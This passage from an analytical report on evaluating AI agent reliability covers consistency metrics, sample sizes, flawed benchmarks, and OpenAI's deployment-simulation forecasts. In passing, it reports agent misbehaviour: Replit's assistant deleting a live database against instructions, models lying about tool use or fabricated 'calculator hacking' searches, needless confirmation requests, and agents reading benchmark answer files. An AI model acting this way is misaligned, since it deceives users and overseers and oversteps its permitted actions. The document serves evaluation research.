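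The three robustness metrics are ratios. An agent that solves 80% of tasks normally and 72% when the requests are reworded scores 0.9. Because the ratio compares averages, it can hide changes in the results of individual tasks. If rewording causes the agent to fail ten tasks it had solved and solve ten it had failed, the score is still 1, even though twenty customers' results depended on how they phrased their requests. The ratio also doesn't show whether the agent is any good, since one that solves 20% of tasks under all conditions scores 1.

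#### Predictability

Calibration and discrimination are easy to confuse. Suppose the retailer's agent handles 100 requests and gets 80 right. If it reports 80% confidence on every request, its calibration is perfect, but the retailer can't use those scores to tell which 20 to check. A second agent also gets 80 right, but reports 95% confidence on each success and 30% on each failure. Its calibration is only 0.90, because its confidence is too low on successes and too high on failures, but its discrimination is 1. The retailer can catch all 20 errors by sending everything below 50% to staff. The Brier score reflects both properties, and is 0.98 for the second agent and 0.84 for the first.

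Random confidence figures would score 0.5 on discrimination. Discrimination is more useful than calibration to a business that wants to automate the safe cases and have people handle the doubtful ones. Poor calibration is fairly easy to fix, because a team that finds that "90% confident" answers are right 55% of the time can relabel the scale. Relabeling doesn't fix poor discrimination, because the confidence figures don't contain the information needed to tell right answers from wrong ones.

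#### Severity

The safety score is 1 − violation rate × average severity. A low-severity violation counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1. If an agent breaks a rule on 6.4% of tasks and the average severity is 0.6, its safety score is 0.96.

These weights vary much less than the costs a business faces. For the retailer, a refund to the wrong person costs 400 times as much as an ordinary mistake, but the worst violation here counts only four times as much as the mildest. An agent that commits a minor violation on 6.4% of tasks gets the same safety score as one that does something disastrous on 1.6%. The scale is also inconsistent. The instructions to the model grader describe exposing personal data as "high" severity, worth 6 to 8 points out of 10, but the formula treats any score from just above 5.5 to 8 as a medium violation, with half the maximum weight. A company that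 adopts the method would do better to use weights based on its own costs.

The overall reliability score is the average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because good results elsewhere could hide a rare disaster in the average.

### Fifteen models on two tests

Rabanser and colleagues applied the metrics to 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, using two tests, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA contains conceptually simple questions that take several steps of browsing, opening files or running code to answer. People usually get more than 90% of them right. The study used 165 of these questions and counted an answer as correct only if it matched the key. In τ-bench, the agent talks to a simulated airline customer, looks things up in a database and changes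 bookings under a written policy. A program then compares the final database with the correct one. The study used only the 26 airline tasks that other researchers had verified, because those researchers had found errors in the other 24.

Each agent did every task five times, with randomness turned off where the model allowed it. GPT-4o rewrote each request five times, with the typos, abbreviations and missing capitals of a hurried user. The researchers also made tools fail and changed date formats and the names of data fields. After every task, they asked the agent how confident it was, from 0 to 100. GPT-4o also searched the records of the runs for violations such as wrong refund amounts or skipped identity checks.

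Over 24 months of releases, accuracy climbed steadily but overall reliability rose only slightly. Reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA, where GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 were no more reliable than their predecessors. Calibration improved clearly, especially in Claude models, and recent models broke fewer rules, although wrong charges and refunds remained the most common violation. Outcome consistency stayed low, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones, perhaps because larger models have more ways to attempt a task and so vary more between runs.

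Two of Princeton's result pages, Princeton University's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton University's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, show how uneven the progress was between two OpenAI models released four months apart:

| Measure on τ-bench | GPT-5.2 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 |
| Outcome consistency | 0.80 | 0.83 |
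| Robustness to rewording | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Calibration | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Discrimination | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| Compliance | 0.95 | 0.94 |

Accuracy rose by 19 points, and the model became much better at judging its own work. Outcome consistency barely changed, by less than it would have if just one of the 26 tasks had gone from succeeding half the time to giving the same result every time. Compliance fell slightly, against the general trend. On GAIA, GPT-5.5's accuracy was 62.8% and its combined score across all consistency metrics was 0.61, compared with 0.84 on τ-bench, according to Princeton University's *Agent* page for the model.

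#### Rewording and faults

Most agents coped well with failing tools and changed data formats but varied widely in how they handled reworded requests. Rewording reduced accuracy only slightly for most of the leading models on τ-bench, but substantially for several of them on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading does limited damage, whereas an agent browsing the web can start with the wrong approach and continue with it. Some of the loss may come from the rewordings themselves. A model wrote them, and the paper describes filtering out only formatting debris and very short versions, not versions that changed the meaning.

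The good results with failing tools need some caution because the test was mild. The researchers injected a fault into 20% of tool calls, but according to their published pseudocode, the program that injects the fault then retries the call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success. All three retries fail 10.5% of the time, so the agent would see an error on only about 2% of its calls.

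*Claw-Eval* (2026) tested harsher conditions, in which up to 60% of calls to simulated services failed or responded slowly, and found a different pattern. As the fault rate rose, pass@3 stayed almost flat but pass^3 dropped sharply, so the agents could usually succeed at least once in three attempts but not every time. Claude Opus 4.6 held up best. At the highest fault rate, it still succeeded on all three attempts on 56.5% of tasks, though the gap between its pass@3 and pass^3 had grown from 9.9 to 20.5 points. A retailer whose bookings database often times out should therefore directly test how consistently its agent handles timeouts.

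#### Confidence

Better calibration did not always bring better discrimination. Discrimination generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the newest models did worse than older ones. Across both tests, the most accurate of the 15 agents scored 0.54 for discrimination, barely above chance. Most agents were severely overconfident on τ-bench, and setting aside their least confident answers hardly raised the accuracy of the rest. Only for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did this raise accuracy modestly.

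On other tasks, agents are underconfident. Nadgir and colleagues ran five agents repeatedly on their test of reproducing scientific results. The agents succeeded 93% of the time, but their average stated confidence was 32.1%. None was better than chance at telling its successes from its failures. The agents were less confident when more of their commands failed, but the number of failed commands was unrelated to whether the final answer was right. A business can't assume that an agent's confidence means the same thing in its own setting as it did in a published test.

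Air Canada's chatbot told a customer that he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling, which the airline's policy did not allow. The answer included no warning that it might be wrong. A Canadian tribunal held the airline responsible and ordered it to pay damages.

#### Later models

The study covers models only up to May 2026. *DMAIC-Bench* (2026), from October, gave newer models three attempts at each of its multi-stage analytical tasks. The results depend heavily on the group of tasks. In one group, GLM-5.3-Flash got everything right at least once on 54% of tasks, but on all three attempts on only 31%. In a group where agents did very badly, 11 of 13 never got a task right on all three attempts, and the best did so on 11% of tasks. In a third group, GPT-6 Astra's pass@3 and pass^3 were equal, which means it passed or failed each task consistently across all three attempts. This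 shows consistency on only one kind of task, and no one has published the full set of twelve metrics for this model.

### What the overall score depends on

Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that two tests cover a small part of what agents do. The difference between GAIA and τ-bench is a reason not to assume that the scores apply to a third kind of work. The researchers also used only one agent design per test, and other designs could give quite different results. The software around the model affects consistency independently of the model. For example, until the researchers fixed it, a missing component made the GAIA agent fail every task with an Excel file, and a task that an agent always fails counts as perfectly consistent.

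They found worse problems in the same check. Agents could open a file containing the GAIA answers or find copies online. The final version blocks the known routes to the answers. Turning off randomness may also have made agents look more consistent than they would be in products, where developers often leave it on to get better answers. A model graded the safety results, so they include the errors that model graders make.

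The main finding compares the growth of two scores that have different scales, a problem missing from the list of limitations. Even the lowest-ranked agent, with 16.7% accuracy, has an overall reliability of 0.69, partly because consistent failure counts as consistency and partly because nearly every agent does well on robustness. The top-ranked agent has 74.6% accuracy and a reliability of 0.87, so the raw gap between the two agents is much larger in accuracy than in reliability. However, the top agent's shortfall from a perfect score is 70% smaller than the lowest agent's in accuracy and 58% smaller in reliability. Reliability still lags on this measure, but by much less than in the raw scores. The results for individual metrics, such as outcome consistency, which barely improves, are more convincing than the slow rise of the average.

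Equal weights are also a choice. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) adopts most of these metrics but keeps each result separate. The evaluator sets a minimum for each before the runs begin, much as GitHub did with its limit on lost recall. This approach suits a buyer better than a single score.

Reliability engineers have a more basic complaint about scores of this kind. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that a claim of reliability is meaningful only with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use, and evidence gathered under those conditions. A new prompt or tool can make that evidence out of date. Rabanser and colleagues largely agree that general-purpose agents lack what such a claim needs, since they have no agreed definition of failure and no fixed set of demands. They describe their metrics as a first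 step until the field works these out. The retailer knows which requests arrive and what counts as a wrong refund, so it can compute most of the twelve metrics for its own system and make a much more definite claim than they can.

The study's argument that its metrics could have predicted well-known accidents is less persuasive. In one of these accidents, Replit's AI assistant deleted a live database despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues think that testing different wordings of the instruction would have shown whether the agent obeyed it. It might have, but they chose the metric after they knew what had gone wrong.

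### Task length at 50% and 80% success

METR's estimates of how long a task an agent can complete also show the gap between capability and reliability. METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert, and estimates the length at which an agent succeeds half the time. *Beyond pass@1* cites METR's finding that this length doubled every seven months from 2019 to 2024. METR's estimate of the length at which an agent succeeds 80% of the time is much shorter.

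The length of task that an agent completes half the time is a poor guide to the work a company could hand over without checking. If the odds of success are inversely proportional to task length, an agent that succeeds on half of eight-hour tasks will succeed on 80% of two-hour tasks, but will reach 99% only on tasks shorter than five minutes. Real agents' success can fall faster or more slowly than this, so the exact lengths will differ.

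Even the 80% length measures an average, not consistency. *Beyond pass@1* argues that a 50% success rate on two-hour tasks could come from an agent with a steady approach or from one that sometimes succeeds completely and sometimes fails disastrously, and the same is true of an 80% rate. Unlike a single length, METR's repeated runs with GPT-5 distinguish steady results from erratic ones.

### Whether capable models become reliable anyway

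Reliability needs to be measured separately from accuracy because two agents with the same accuracy can fail in very different ways, as Harbour and Quill do. One objection is that work on capability will eventually produce agents that get everything right, and such agents would also be consistent and right to report 100% confidence every time. Rabanser and colleagues reply in an appendix that this argument is correct in the limit but "practically vacuous". Agents are still far from perfect on realistic tests, and researchers keep writing harder ones.

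Princeton University's own results give the objection some support, since the six most accurate agents in its table are also the six most reliable. Nadgir and colleagues likewise found that the more accurate of their five agents were more consistent, though they call the sample small.

Part of this link is arithmetic, however. An agent that succeeds 93% of the time can't score below 0.74 on outcome consistency, because it fails too rarely for its results to vary more. At 60%, the lowest possible score is 0.04. Accuracy also affects the Brier score. An agent that gives its true average success rate as its confidence on every task doesn't distinguish between tasks at all, but it scores 0.76 if that rate is 60.3% and 0.84 if it is 79.5%. Those are the accuracies of GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5 on τ-bench, where their actual Brier scores were 0.69 and 0.84. So GPT-5.2 scored worse than it would have by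 always giving its average success rate, and GPT-5.5 scored about the same. Rabanser and colleagues describe their dimensions as independent of raw capability, but that is too strong, since both of these scores rise partly because accuracy does.

But accuracy is only loosely related to reliability among the agents a buyer would be choosing between. Among the top six, the most accurate agent comes third for reliability, and the least accurate, at 66.5%, has the same reliability score as one at 79.1%. Further down, an agent with 27.6% accuracy has a higher reliability score than one with 52.8%. Nadgir and colleagues' agents are the best evidence against waiting for capability to solve the problem. They were right 93% of the time, but their confidence did not help identify the wrong answers. Greater capability reduces the number of errors but, on present evidence, does not make the remaining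 ones easier to spot. A company with 10,000 requests a month and 99% accuracy would have 100 errors to find each month, and finding them would depend on discrimination or on a pattern like Harbour's.

### When variety is useful

Another objection is that people don't always want consistency. Someone using a model to think of shop names would be annoyed to get the same ten every time. An agent that tries different routes may also get past an obstacle that stops one with a fixed routine, and developers who train too hard for consistency may prevent a model from discovering better methods. Rabanser and colleagues accept all of this. They reply that users can reweight the metrics, drop one, or treat one as information instead of a target, and they suggest dropping consistency of actions for open-ended creative work.

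That answer is reasonable for a company assessing its own system, but it makes a public ranking by overall reliability harder to defend, because the ranking's publisher has already chosen the weights. It also helps to specify what should stay the same. The retailer wants two customers with the same broken sofa to get the same refund, but their apology letters can differ.

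## How much evidence a reliability claim needs

A system that makes no mistakes in a test may have had too few chances to make one. The furniture retailer wants at most one refund in 1,000 to go to the wrong person. If it tries a system on 26 refunds and all of them reach the right customer, it learns very little about whether the system meets that limit.

### A test with no failures

Suppose a system fails on a share p of requests. The chance that it handles n independent requests correctly in a row is (1 − p)^n. With a failure rate of 11%, the chance of 26 successes in a row is about 5%, and with a higher rate it is smaller still. By convention, statisticians rule out failure rates that would produce so good a result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate they can't rule out is

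p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The calculation is a special case of a method that Clopper and Pearson published in 1934. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) uses that method to judge whether an agent has really improved.

| Requests, all handled correctly | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 26 | 10.9% |
| 165 | 1.8% |
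| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

The top two rows match the number of tasks that Rabanser and colleagues took from τ-bench and GAIA. An agent with a perfect score on the 26 airline tasks could still fail one customer in nine. That is an upper limit, and the true rate may be far lower. A company that wants to claim 99.9% reliability needs about 3,000 trials without a failure.

A test that allows no failures will often reject good systems. A system that fails once in 2,000 requests has half the failure rate the retailer allows, but it has only a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 requests without a failure. A larger test can allow a few failures. About 4,700 requests with one failure, or about 6,300 with two, support the same claim. The retailer has to choose the size of the test in advance, because a team that keeps testing until the results look good will eventually get a lucky stretch.

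Testing many systems causes the same problem. If ten systems each fail 11% of the time and the retailer tests each on 26 requests, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 40%.

Some targets are too strict to verify with this kind of testing. Rabanser and colleagues note that the US aviation regulator aims for one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Showing that by testing alone would take three billion hours without such an error, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft. Aviation and nuclear engineers also study how a system can fail, and the US nuclear regulator models thousands of possible failures in a reactor. The retailer would likewise gain more from a program that checks each refund's recipient than from more tests.

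### Repeated and similar tasks

The formula assumes independent trials. Five runs of each of the 26 airline tasks make 130 runs, and if those were independent, a perfect score would put the limit at 2.3% instead of 10.9%.

How much repeated runs add depends on how the system fails. Quill makes errors at random in 10% of runs, so it has about a one-in-a-million chance of getting through 130 runs without one. Harbour gets a perfect score whenever the 26 requests include no gift-card order. The chance of that is 6.5%, and running each request five times doesn't change it. Repeated runs are good at exposing random failures, but they can't expose a failure on a kind of request that isn't in the test.

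Most systems are in between, and survey statisticians have a formula for such cases. If a team runs m tasks K times each, the runs are worth about

mK / (1 + (K − 1)ρ)

independent trials, where ρ is the correlation between two runs of the same task. GPT-5.5's published accuracy and outcome consistency on τ-bench imply a correlation of about 0.67, so its 130 runs told the researchers about as much about its average success rate as 35 separate tasks would have.

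Tasks that differ only on the surface may not count as independent trials. If a team writes 30 refund cases and uses a model to produce 100 variations of each, it has 3,000 cases. But if the system handles either all the variations of a case or none of them, the 3,000 cases provide only as much evidence as 30 independent trials.

### Requests outside the sample

Even a test of 3,000 independent requests is evidence only about requests of the same kind, in the same proportions. It also provides much weaker evidence about small groups than about the total. If 1% of the requests are attempts at fraud, the test contains only 30. Getting all 30 right still leaves an upper limit of nearly 10% on the failure rate for fraud attempts, so a system with a sound claim to 99.9% reliability overall could pay almost one fraudster in ten. Fraudsters who find a weakness will also use it again, which will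 raise their share of the requests above 1%.

The evidence also applies only to the system the team tested. Pan, Hong and Xie suggest writing up the whole argument as a "reliability case", which states the conditions of use, the measurements, and the events that would make the evidence outdated.

### When the test is wrong

All of this assumes that the test marks answers correctly. Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Benchmarks Do Not Test Reliability*, found that errors in the answer keys of popular benchmarks were widespread and hid real failures. If 30 of the 1,000 answers in a key are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%. A model that scores 96% has made ten real mistakes, but they are mixed in with 30 false ones, and an evaluator could easily blame the key for all 40.

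Vendrow and colleagues revised examples from fifteen existing benchmarks to remove errors and ambiguous questions, and called the results "platinum benchmarks". The leading models of the time still failed some elementary-school word problems in these benchmarks, and consistently got particular patterns of question wrong.

Later checks of other benchmarks have found much higher error rates. *SALUS* (2026) reviewed a random 200 of the 1,534 tasks in the development set of BIRD, a benchmark in which a model turns a question into a database query. It found errors in 68, or 34%. BIRD's team had revised the benchmark by hand in November 2025, but that update left 47 of the 68 tasks unchanged.

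The airline part of τ-bench was worse. In 2025 Cuadron and colleagues found wrong answers or ambiguous instructions in 24 of its 50 tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues left those tasks out. Agents were much more accurate on the remaining 26 than on the full set, and their calibration improved even more. An agent that is always right and always 100% confident looks overconfident on a tenth of tasks if a tenth of the answer key is wrong. Consistency didn't reliably improve, perhaps because an agent that gives the same right answer five times to a task with a wrong key is marked wrong all five times, which still counts as consistent.

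Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, read the records of agents' runs on the same airline tasks. They found that errors and ambiguities in the tasks made the agents' pass^5 look nearly 50% too low. They also found failures that the scores didn't show and that would probably be disastrous in real use.

#### False failures and false passes

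Grading mistakes that fail a good answer are fairly easy to find, because somebody usually reads the failures. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes a typical one in programming tests, where a program passes only if it prints an exact error message that was missing from the task description.

Grading mistakes that pass a bad answer are more dangerous for a reliability claim than those that fail a good one, because people rarely investigate successes. *Veritas* (2026) points out that on 24 airline tasks in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, the correct solution doesn't change the database, so the checker gives the same verdict to an agent that handles the request properly and to one that does nothing. *VerifierBench* (2026) excluded 35 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a test of agents that use a command line, because the software that read the results counted skipped checks as passes.

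Each task that the model passes whatever it answers reduces the number of useful trials by one. A model grader that misses failures has a similar effect. If a grader that catches 80% of failures finds none, the retailer needs about 3,750 conversations instead of 3,000 to support the 99.9% claim.

Two simple checks catch many of these faults before any model takes the test. The reference solution should pass, and an agent that does nothing should fail. *Veritas* ran both checks on Terminal-Bench. The reference solutions failed their own tests on 22 of 66 tasks, although the cause may have been the researchers' setup and not the tasks. A team that writes its own test should expect to correct a good deal of it. *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026) reviewed its 580 new customer-service tasks by hand and found that 101 needed correcting.

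A team also has to check some of the passes. If it looks only at failures, every mistake it finds raises the score.

### How low a failure rate has to be

Few decisions need 99.9% reliability. Suppose each request the system handles saves the retailer $4 in staff time, and each error costs $150 on average. If p is the failure rate, the retailer gains 4 − 150p dollars per request on average, so it breaks even when p is 4/150, or about 2.7%.

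Now suppose an employee checks each answer before it goes out. The check costs $2 and catches 90% of the errors. The gain becomes 4 − 2 − 15p, and the break-even point rises to 2/15, or 13.3%.

| Failure rate | Gain per request, no review | Gain per request, with review |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | $3.25 | $1.93 |
| 2% | $1.00 | $1.70 |
| 5% | −$3.50 | $1.25 |
| 10% | −$11.00 | $0.50 |

Review is worth its cost once the failure rate is above about 1.5%. It also reduces the evidence the retailer needs before launch. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2.7% takes 111 requests without a failure, while showing that it is below 13.3% takes only 21. The perfect score on 26 tasks, which was useless for the 99.9% claim, would just about justify a launch with review. Each reviewed request is also a trial, so the retailer can collect evidence for dropping the review while the system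 is already saving money.

The two 90% systems have very different financial results at these prices. Harbour saves $36,000 a month if staff take the 1,000 gift-card orders and it handles the other 9,000 requests. Quill loses $110,000 a month without review and gains $5,000 a month with it.

The weak point in this calculation is the share of errors that reviewers catch. Staff who approve good answers all day may stop reading closely, and if they catch only 70% of errors, the break-even point falls from 13.3% to 4.4%. The retailer can test them by slipping in known errors, but the result is only an estimate. If staff catch 45 out of 50, their true catch rate could be anywhere from 78% to 97%. The calculation also leaves out the cost of correcting the errors they catch. If each correction costs $4, the system with review breaks even at about 10.8%.

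An average of $150 can also hide rare, expensive errors. A misdirected refund costs the retailer $2,000. If one request in 1,000 led to such a refund, these refunds alone would cost $2 per request, half of what the system saves. A test with 111 requests can't rule out that rate, and one with 3,000 barely can.

### Referring doubtful cases to a person

If the system gives a trustworthy probability that each answer is right, the retailer can use the same prices to decide how to handle each request. Above 98.5%, the answer can go straight to the customer. Between 86.7% and 98.5%, a $2 check is worth paying for. Below 86.7%, staff should handle the request themselves. Pan, Hong and Xie count it as a success when a system detects that it lacks support for an answer and passes the case to a person. That is reasonable, but a system that referred every case would then count as perfectly reliable,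 so a company also has to report how many cases its system refers.

The stated probabilities are often wrong, so teams usually choose a threshold from test results instead. They look for the lowest confidence above which the answers meet the target, say 99% correct. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) found that this rule failed in 147 of 190 evaluations, meaning that it exceeded the target error rate in clearly more than 5% of repeated trials. On average it did so in 29% to 48% of trials, depending on the kind of system. There is a good chance that a threshold that only just meets the target on the sample does so by luck, much like the best of several Arena scores that a company chooses to publish.

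A more cautious rule, which leaves a margin for chance, lowered the average to between 1.5% and 2.7% but lost between 51 and 165 decisions in every 1,000. Neither this rule nor a stricter one with a formal guarantee was safe when the inputs changed. One model's accuracy fell from 97.5% on the original sample to 96.5% on new items, and it then missed the promised 99% in 41% of trials with the cautious rule and 30% with the stricter one.

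Instead of comparing just two runs of Quill, a team can run a model several times and accept an answer only if most of the attempts agree. *Eliminating Hallucination-Induced Errors in LLM Code Generation with Functional Clustering* (2025) applies this method to computer programs, and shows that the chance of accepting an answer the model gives only some of the time shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. If a model gives a certain wrong answer half the time, a rule that requires at least nine of ten attempts to agree accepts that answer about 1% of the time, and a rule that requires at least 18 of 20 accepts it about 0.02% of the time. The method wouldn't help with Harbour, because it makes the same mistakes every time.

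### How companies use agents that still make mistakes

Companies have put agents into production without anything like 3,000 failure-free trials. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 people who build agents, between April and November 2025. Their main results cover the 86 survey responses about systems in production or in a pilot with real users. Every question was optional, so most percentages come from fewer people than that:

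| Finding | Share | Number who answered |
|---|---|---|
| Agent takes at most ten steps before a person steps in | 68% | 60 |
| Agent takes fewer than five steps | 47% | 60 |
| People check the outputs | 74% | 31 |
| A model grader checks the outputs | 52% | 31 |
| Technical performance, including reliability, is the biggest challenge | 38% | 29 |

The 74% is based on 31 answers, so even with a random sample the true figure could be anywhere from about 55% to 88%. The sample wasn't random, because many respondents came from the researchers' own professional networks and events.

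In the interviews, these teams described how they manage. Sixteen of the 20 give the agent a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting it plan freely. Six let it read data but not change anything. One of these agents investigates failures in online services and writes a report proposing a repair, which an engineer then carries out. Three teams have the agent work in a copy of the real system. One agent that updates old code tests its changes there, and they reach the live version only after software verifies them. Many teams release an agent to their own employees before customers see it.

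Fifteen of the 20 teams had no set of test cases with expected answers, and relied instead on experts, user feedback and live experiments. Some had good reasons. For example, a team whose agent helps to get insurance approvals learns of a mistake only when a payment falls through or a patient has to wait.

In the break-even formula, most of these measures lower the cost of an error, not the failure rate. If the retailer's system could only draft refunds, and a bad draft cost $20 in wasted time instead of $150, it would break even at a failure rate of 20%. This is a sensible way to use an unreliable system, but it means that finding an agent in production is weak evidence that it is reliable. The study also looked only at systems that had reached production, so it can't show that the restrictions are why they succeeded. The teams were using models such as Claude Opus 4.1 and o3, and companies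 may be giving today's stronger models more freedom.

### Official guidance and legal duties

Official guidance on this problem is partial and mostly recent. NIST took comments until 31 March 2026 on AI 800-2, its draft of voluntary practices for automated benchmarks. The draft presents the number of trials per question mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. Researchers at Princeton University submitted a comment asking NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement and to warn that a single run can't establish reliability.

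In a companion report on the statistics, AI 800-3, NIST used results from 22 models on three benchmarks to separate the sources of variation in a score and to estimate how hard each question is. In August 2026 NIST published another draft, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems*, which is closer to what the retailer needs. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for organisations to build tests around their own objectives.

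None of these documents sets a minimum number of trials for a claim like "99.9% reliable", and neither does governments' joint guidance. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) reports that a network of public institutes from countries including the US, the UK and Japan completed its first guide to good practice in July 2026. The guide (NAAIMES, 2026) doesn't cover how to interpret results. It refers readers to NIST's draft, METR's protocol and the paper by Rabanser and colleagues for agent reliability.

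NIST has so far described the problems of monitoring AI systems after release more than the solutions. *Challenges to the monitoring of deployed AI systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) drew on workshops with practitioners, who repeatedly asked for guidance on how to monitor systems. The report does not require anyone to monitor them.

The European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to monitor them after release. This requirement was originally due to apply to most of these systems from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing it to as late as December 2027. A furniture shop's refund assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but the shop can still be liable for what the assistant tells customers, as Air Canada was for its chatbot.

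## Predicting a new model's failures by replaying past conversations

Before switching to a new model, the furniture retailer could take last month's conversations, remove one of the old model's answers from each, and have the new model write a replacement. OpenAI has done this with ChatGPT. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) call the method deployment simulation and use it to forecast how often a new model will misbehave. They could check the forecasts against real use after OpenAI released each model.

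### From old conversations to a forecast

The researchers draw a random sample of recent conversations with the old model and cut each one off just after a user message. The new model reads everything up to that point, including the old model's earlier replies, and writes the next reply. An automated audit searches these new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list, and they add any important ones. A model grader then checks the replies for each kind of misbehaviour on the list. If it flags 20 out of 200,000 replies for one kind, the forecast for that kind is 10 per 100,000. After the release, the researchers run the same grader with the same instructions on real conversations with the new model and compare the observed rate with the forecast.

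The study covered the reasoning versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, and used about 1.3 million conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. Software removed identifying details from the conversations before the researchers used them. Of the 20 categories of failure in the study, eleven cover content that OpenAI forbids, such as harassment and help with violent crime. Most of the other nine are forms of dishonesty, such as claiming to have finished a task or inventing the result of a search.

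Williams and colleagues made their forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 after the fact. For GPT-5.4, they registered forecasts on 6 March 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They later found two errors in the figures they were comparing their forecasts with. Both had made the simulation look better than it was, and the published results correct them.

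### What an error of 1.75 means

The study measures each error as a ratio, dividing the larger of the forecast and observed rates by the smaller, so a forecast of half or double the observed rate has an error of 2. The average error was 1.75. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), which announced the method, reports a median of 1.5.

Suppose the forecast for some misbehaviour is 1 in 10,000 replies, or 100 cases in a million. If the forecast is off by a factor of 1.75, the real number is about 175 or about 57. A forecast this accurate can distinguish a rare problem from a common one, but it can't show whether a new model is 20% worse than the old one.

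Simply assuming that the new model will misbehave exactly as often as the old one is almost as accurate as the simulation. Calculated from the published rates for GPT-5.4, the average error is 1.75 for the simulation and 1.80 for this assumption (using geometric means, because the errors are ratios). The simulation was closer in 11 of the 20 categories, but it did not show a significant overall advantage on the statistical test that the researchers had registered (p = 0.66, where a convincing result would be below 0.05).

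The paper also reports a correlation of 0.91 between forecast and observed rates on a logarithmic scale. Simply using the old model's rates as the forecast would also correlate well, because some kinds of misbehaviour are a hundred times as common as others and tend to stay that way from one model to the next. For GPT-5.4 alone, the correlation with observed rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for the old model's rates.

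Old rates can never warn of a change, though, and a developer deciding whether to release a model needs such warnings. The record here is mixed, as some of the rates per 100,000 replies show:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
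| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Using the browser as a calculator | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

The simulation correctly predicted that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. It also predicted that use of the browser as a calculator would fall steeply, but that use tripled, so the forecast was too low by a factor of 21. The five largest errors for GPT-5.4 were all underestimates, so those forecasts made the model look better behaved than it was in production.

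OpenAI's announcement emphasises the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In eight of these, the simulation predicted the new rate more accurately than the old rate did. This comparison favours the simulation, because assuming no change is guaranteed to be wrong by at least that factor in these categories, and nobody knows before the release which categories they will be. In the other nine categories, the simulation was more accurate in only three.

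### Predicting whether a problem will grow

Developers often mainly want to know whether a problem will become more or less common. OpenAI already had a test that could be used to predict this, Challenging Prompts, which consists of real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved and covers nine kinds of forbidden content. Across the three releases, there were 13 cases in which one kind of forbidden content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of them, and Challenging Prompts in seven.

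Three of the test's six misses concerned extremist content. The test was saturated on those prompts, with every model scoring perfectly, so it predicted no change, but the rate in actual use rose from 0.1 to 2.0 per 100,000 between GPT-5 and GPT-5.1. Without these three ties, the simulation's lead narrows to nine out of ten against seven out of ten. When the researchers included the categories that Challenging Prompts doesn't cover, the simulation was right on 84% of the large changes.

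The simulation also forecast GPT-5.4's actual rates better than Challenging Prompts did in six of the nine categories (p = 0.047). Williams and colleagues treat this result as unconfirmed because they corrected the Challenging Prompts figures after seeing the outcomes.

Whether a failure rate will rise or fall is easier to predict than the exact rate because the researchers compare one simulated rate with another. A flaw in the simulation cancels out if it affects both models equally.

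To measure such flaws, the researchers replayed GPT-5.4's own conversations with GPT-5.4. A perfect simulation would have reproduced the real rates, but this one didn't, and the mismatch accounted for most of the largest errors. Without it, the worst error would have been about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect that the main cause was running the models through different software from ChatGPT's, a difference they have since fixed. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) includes forecasts from before that model's release, but calls the method "still experimental" because the same check still showed differences. The retailer should begin with this check too, because it would have little reason to trust a forecast for a new model if replaying its current model didn't reproduce its current error rate.

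### A misbehaviour that nobody had listed

GPT-5.1 sometimes used its browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had searched the web. OpenAI calls this "calculator hacking", and it was the only significant new kind of misbehaviour that Williams and colleagues know of in the ChatGPT conversations they studied. Their audit of a simulated GPT-5.1 release found the problem.

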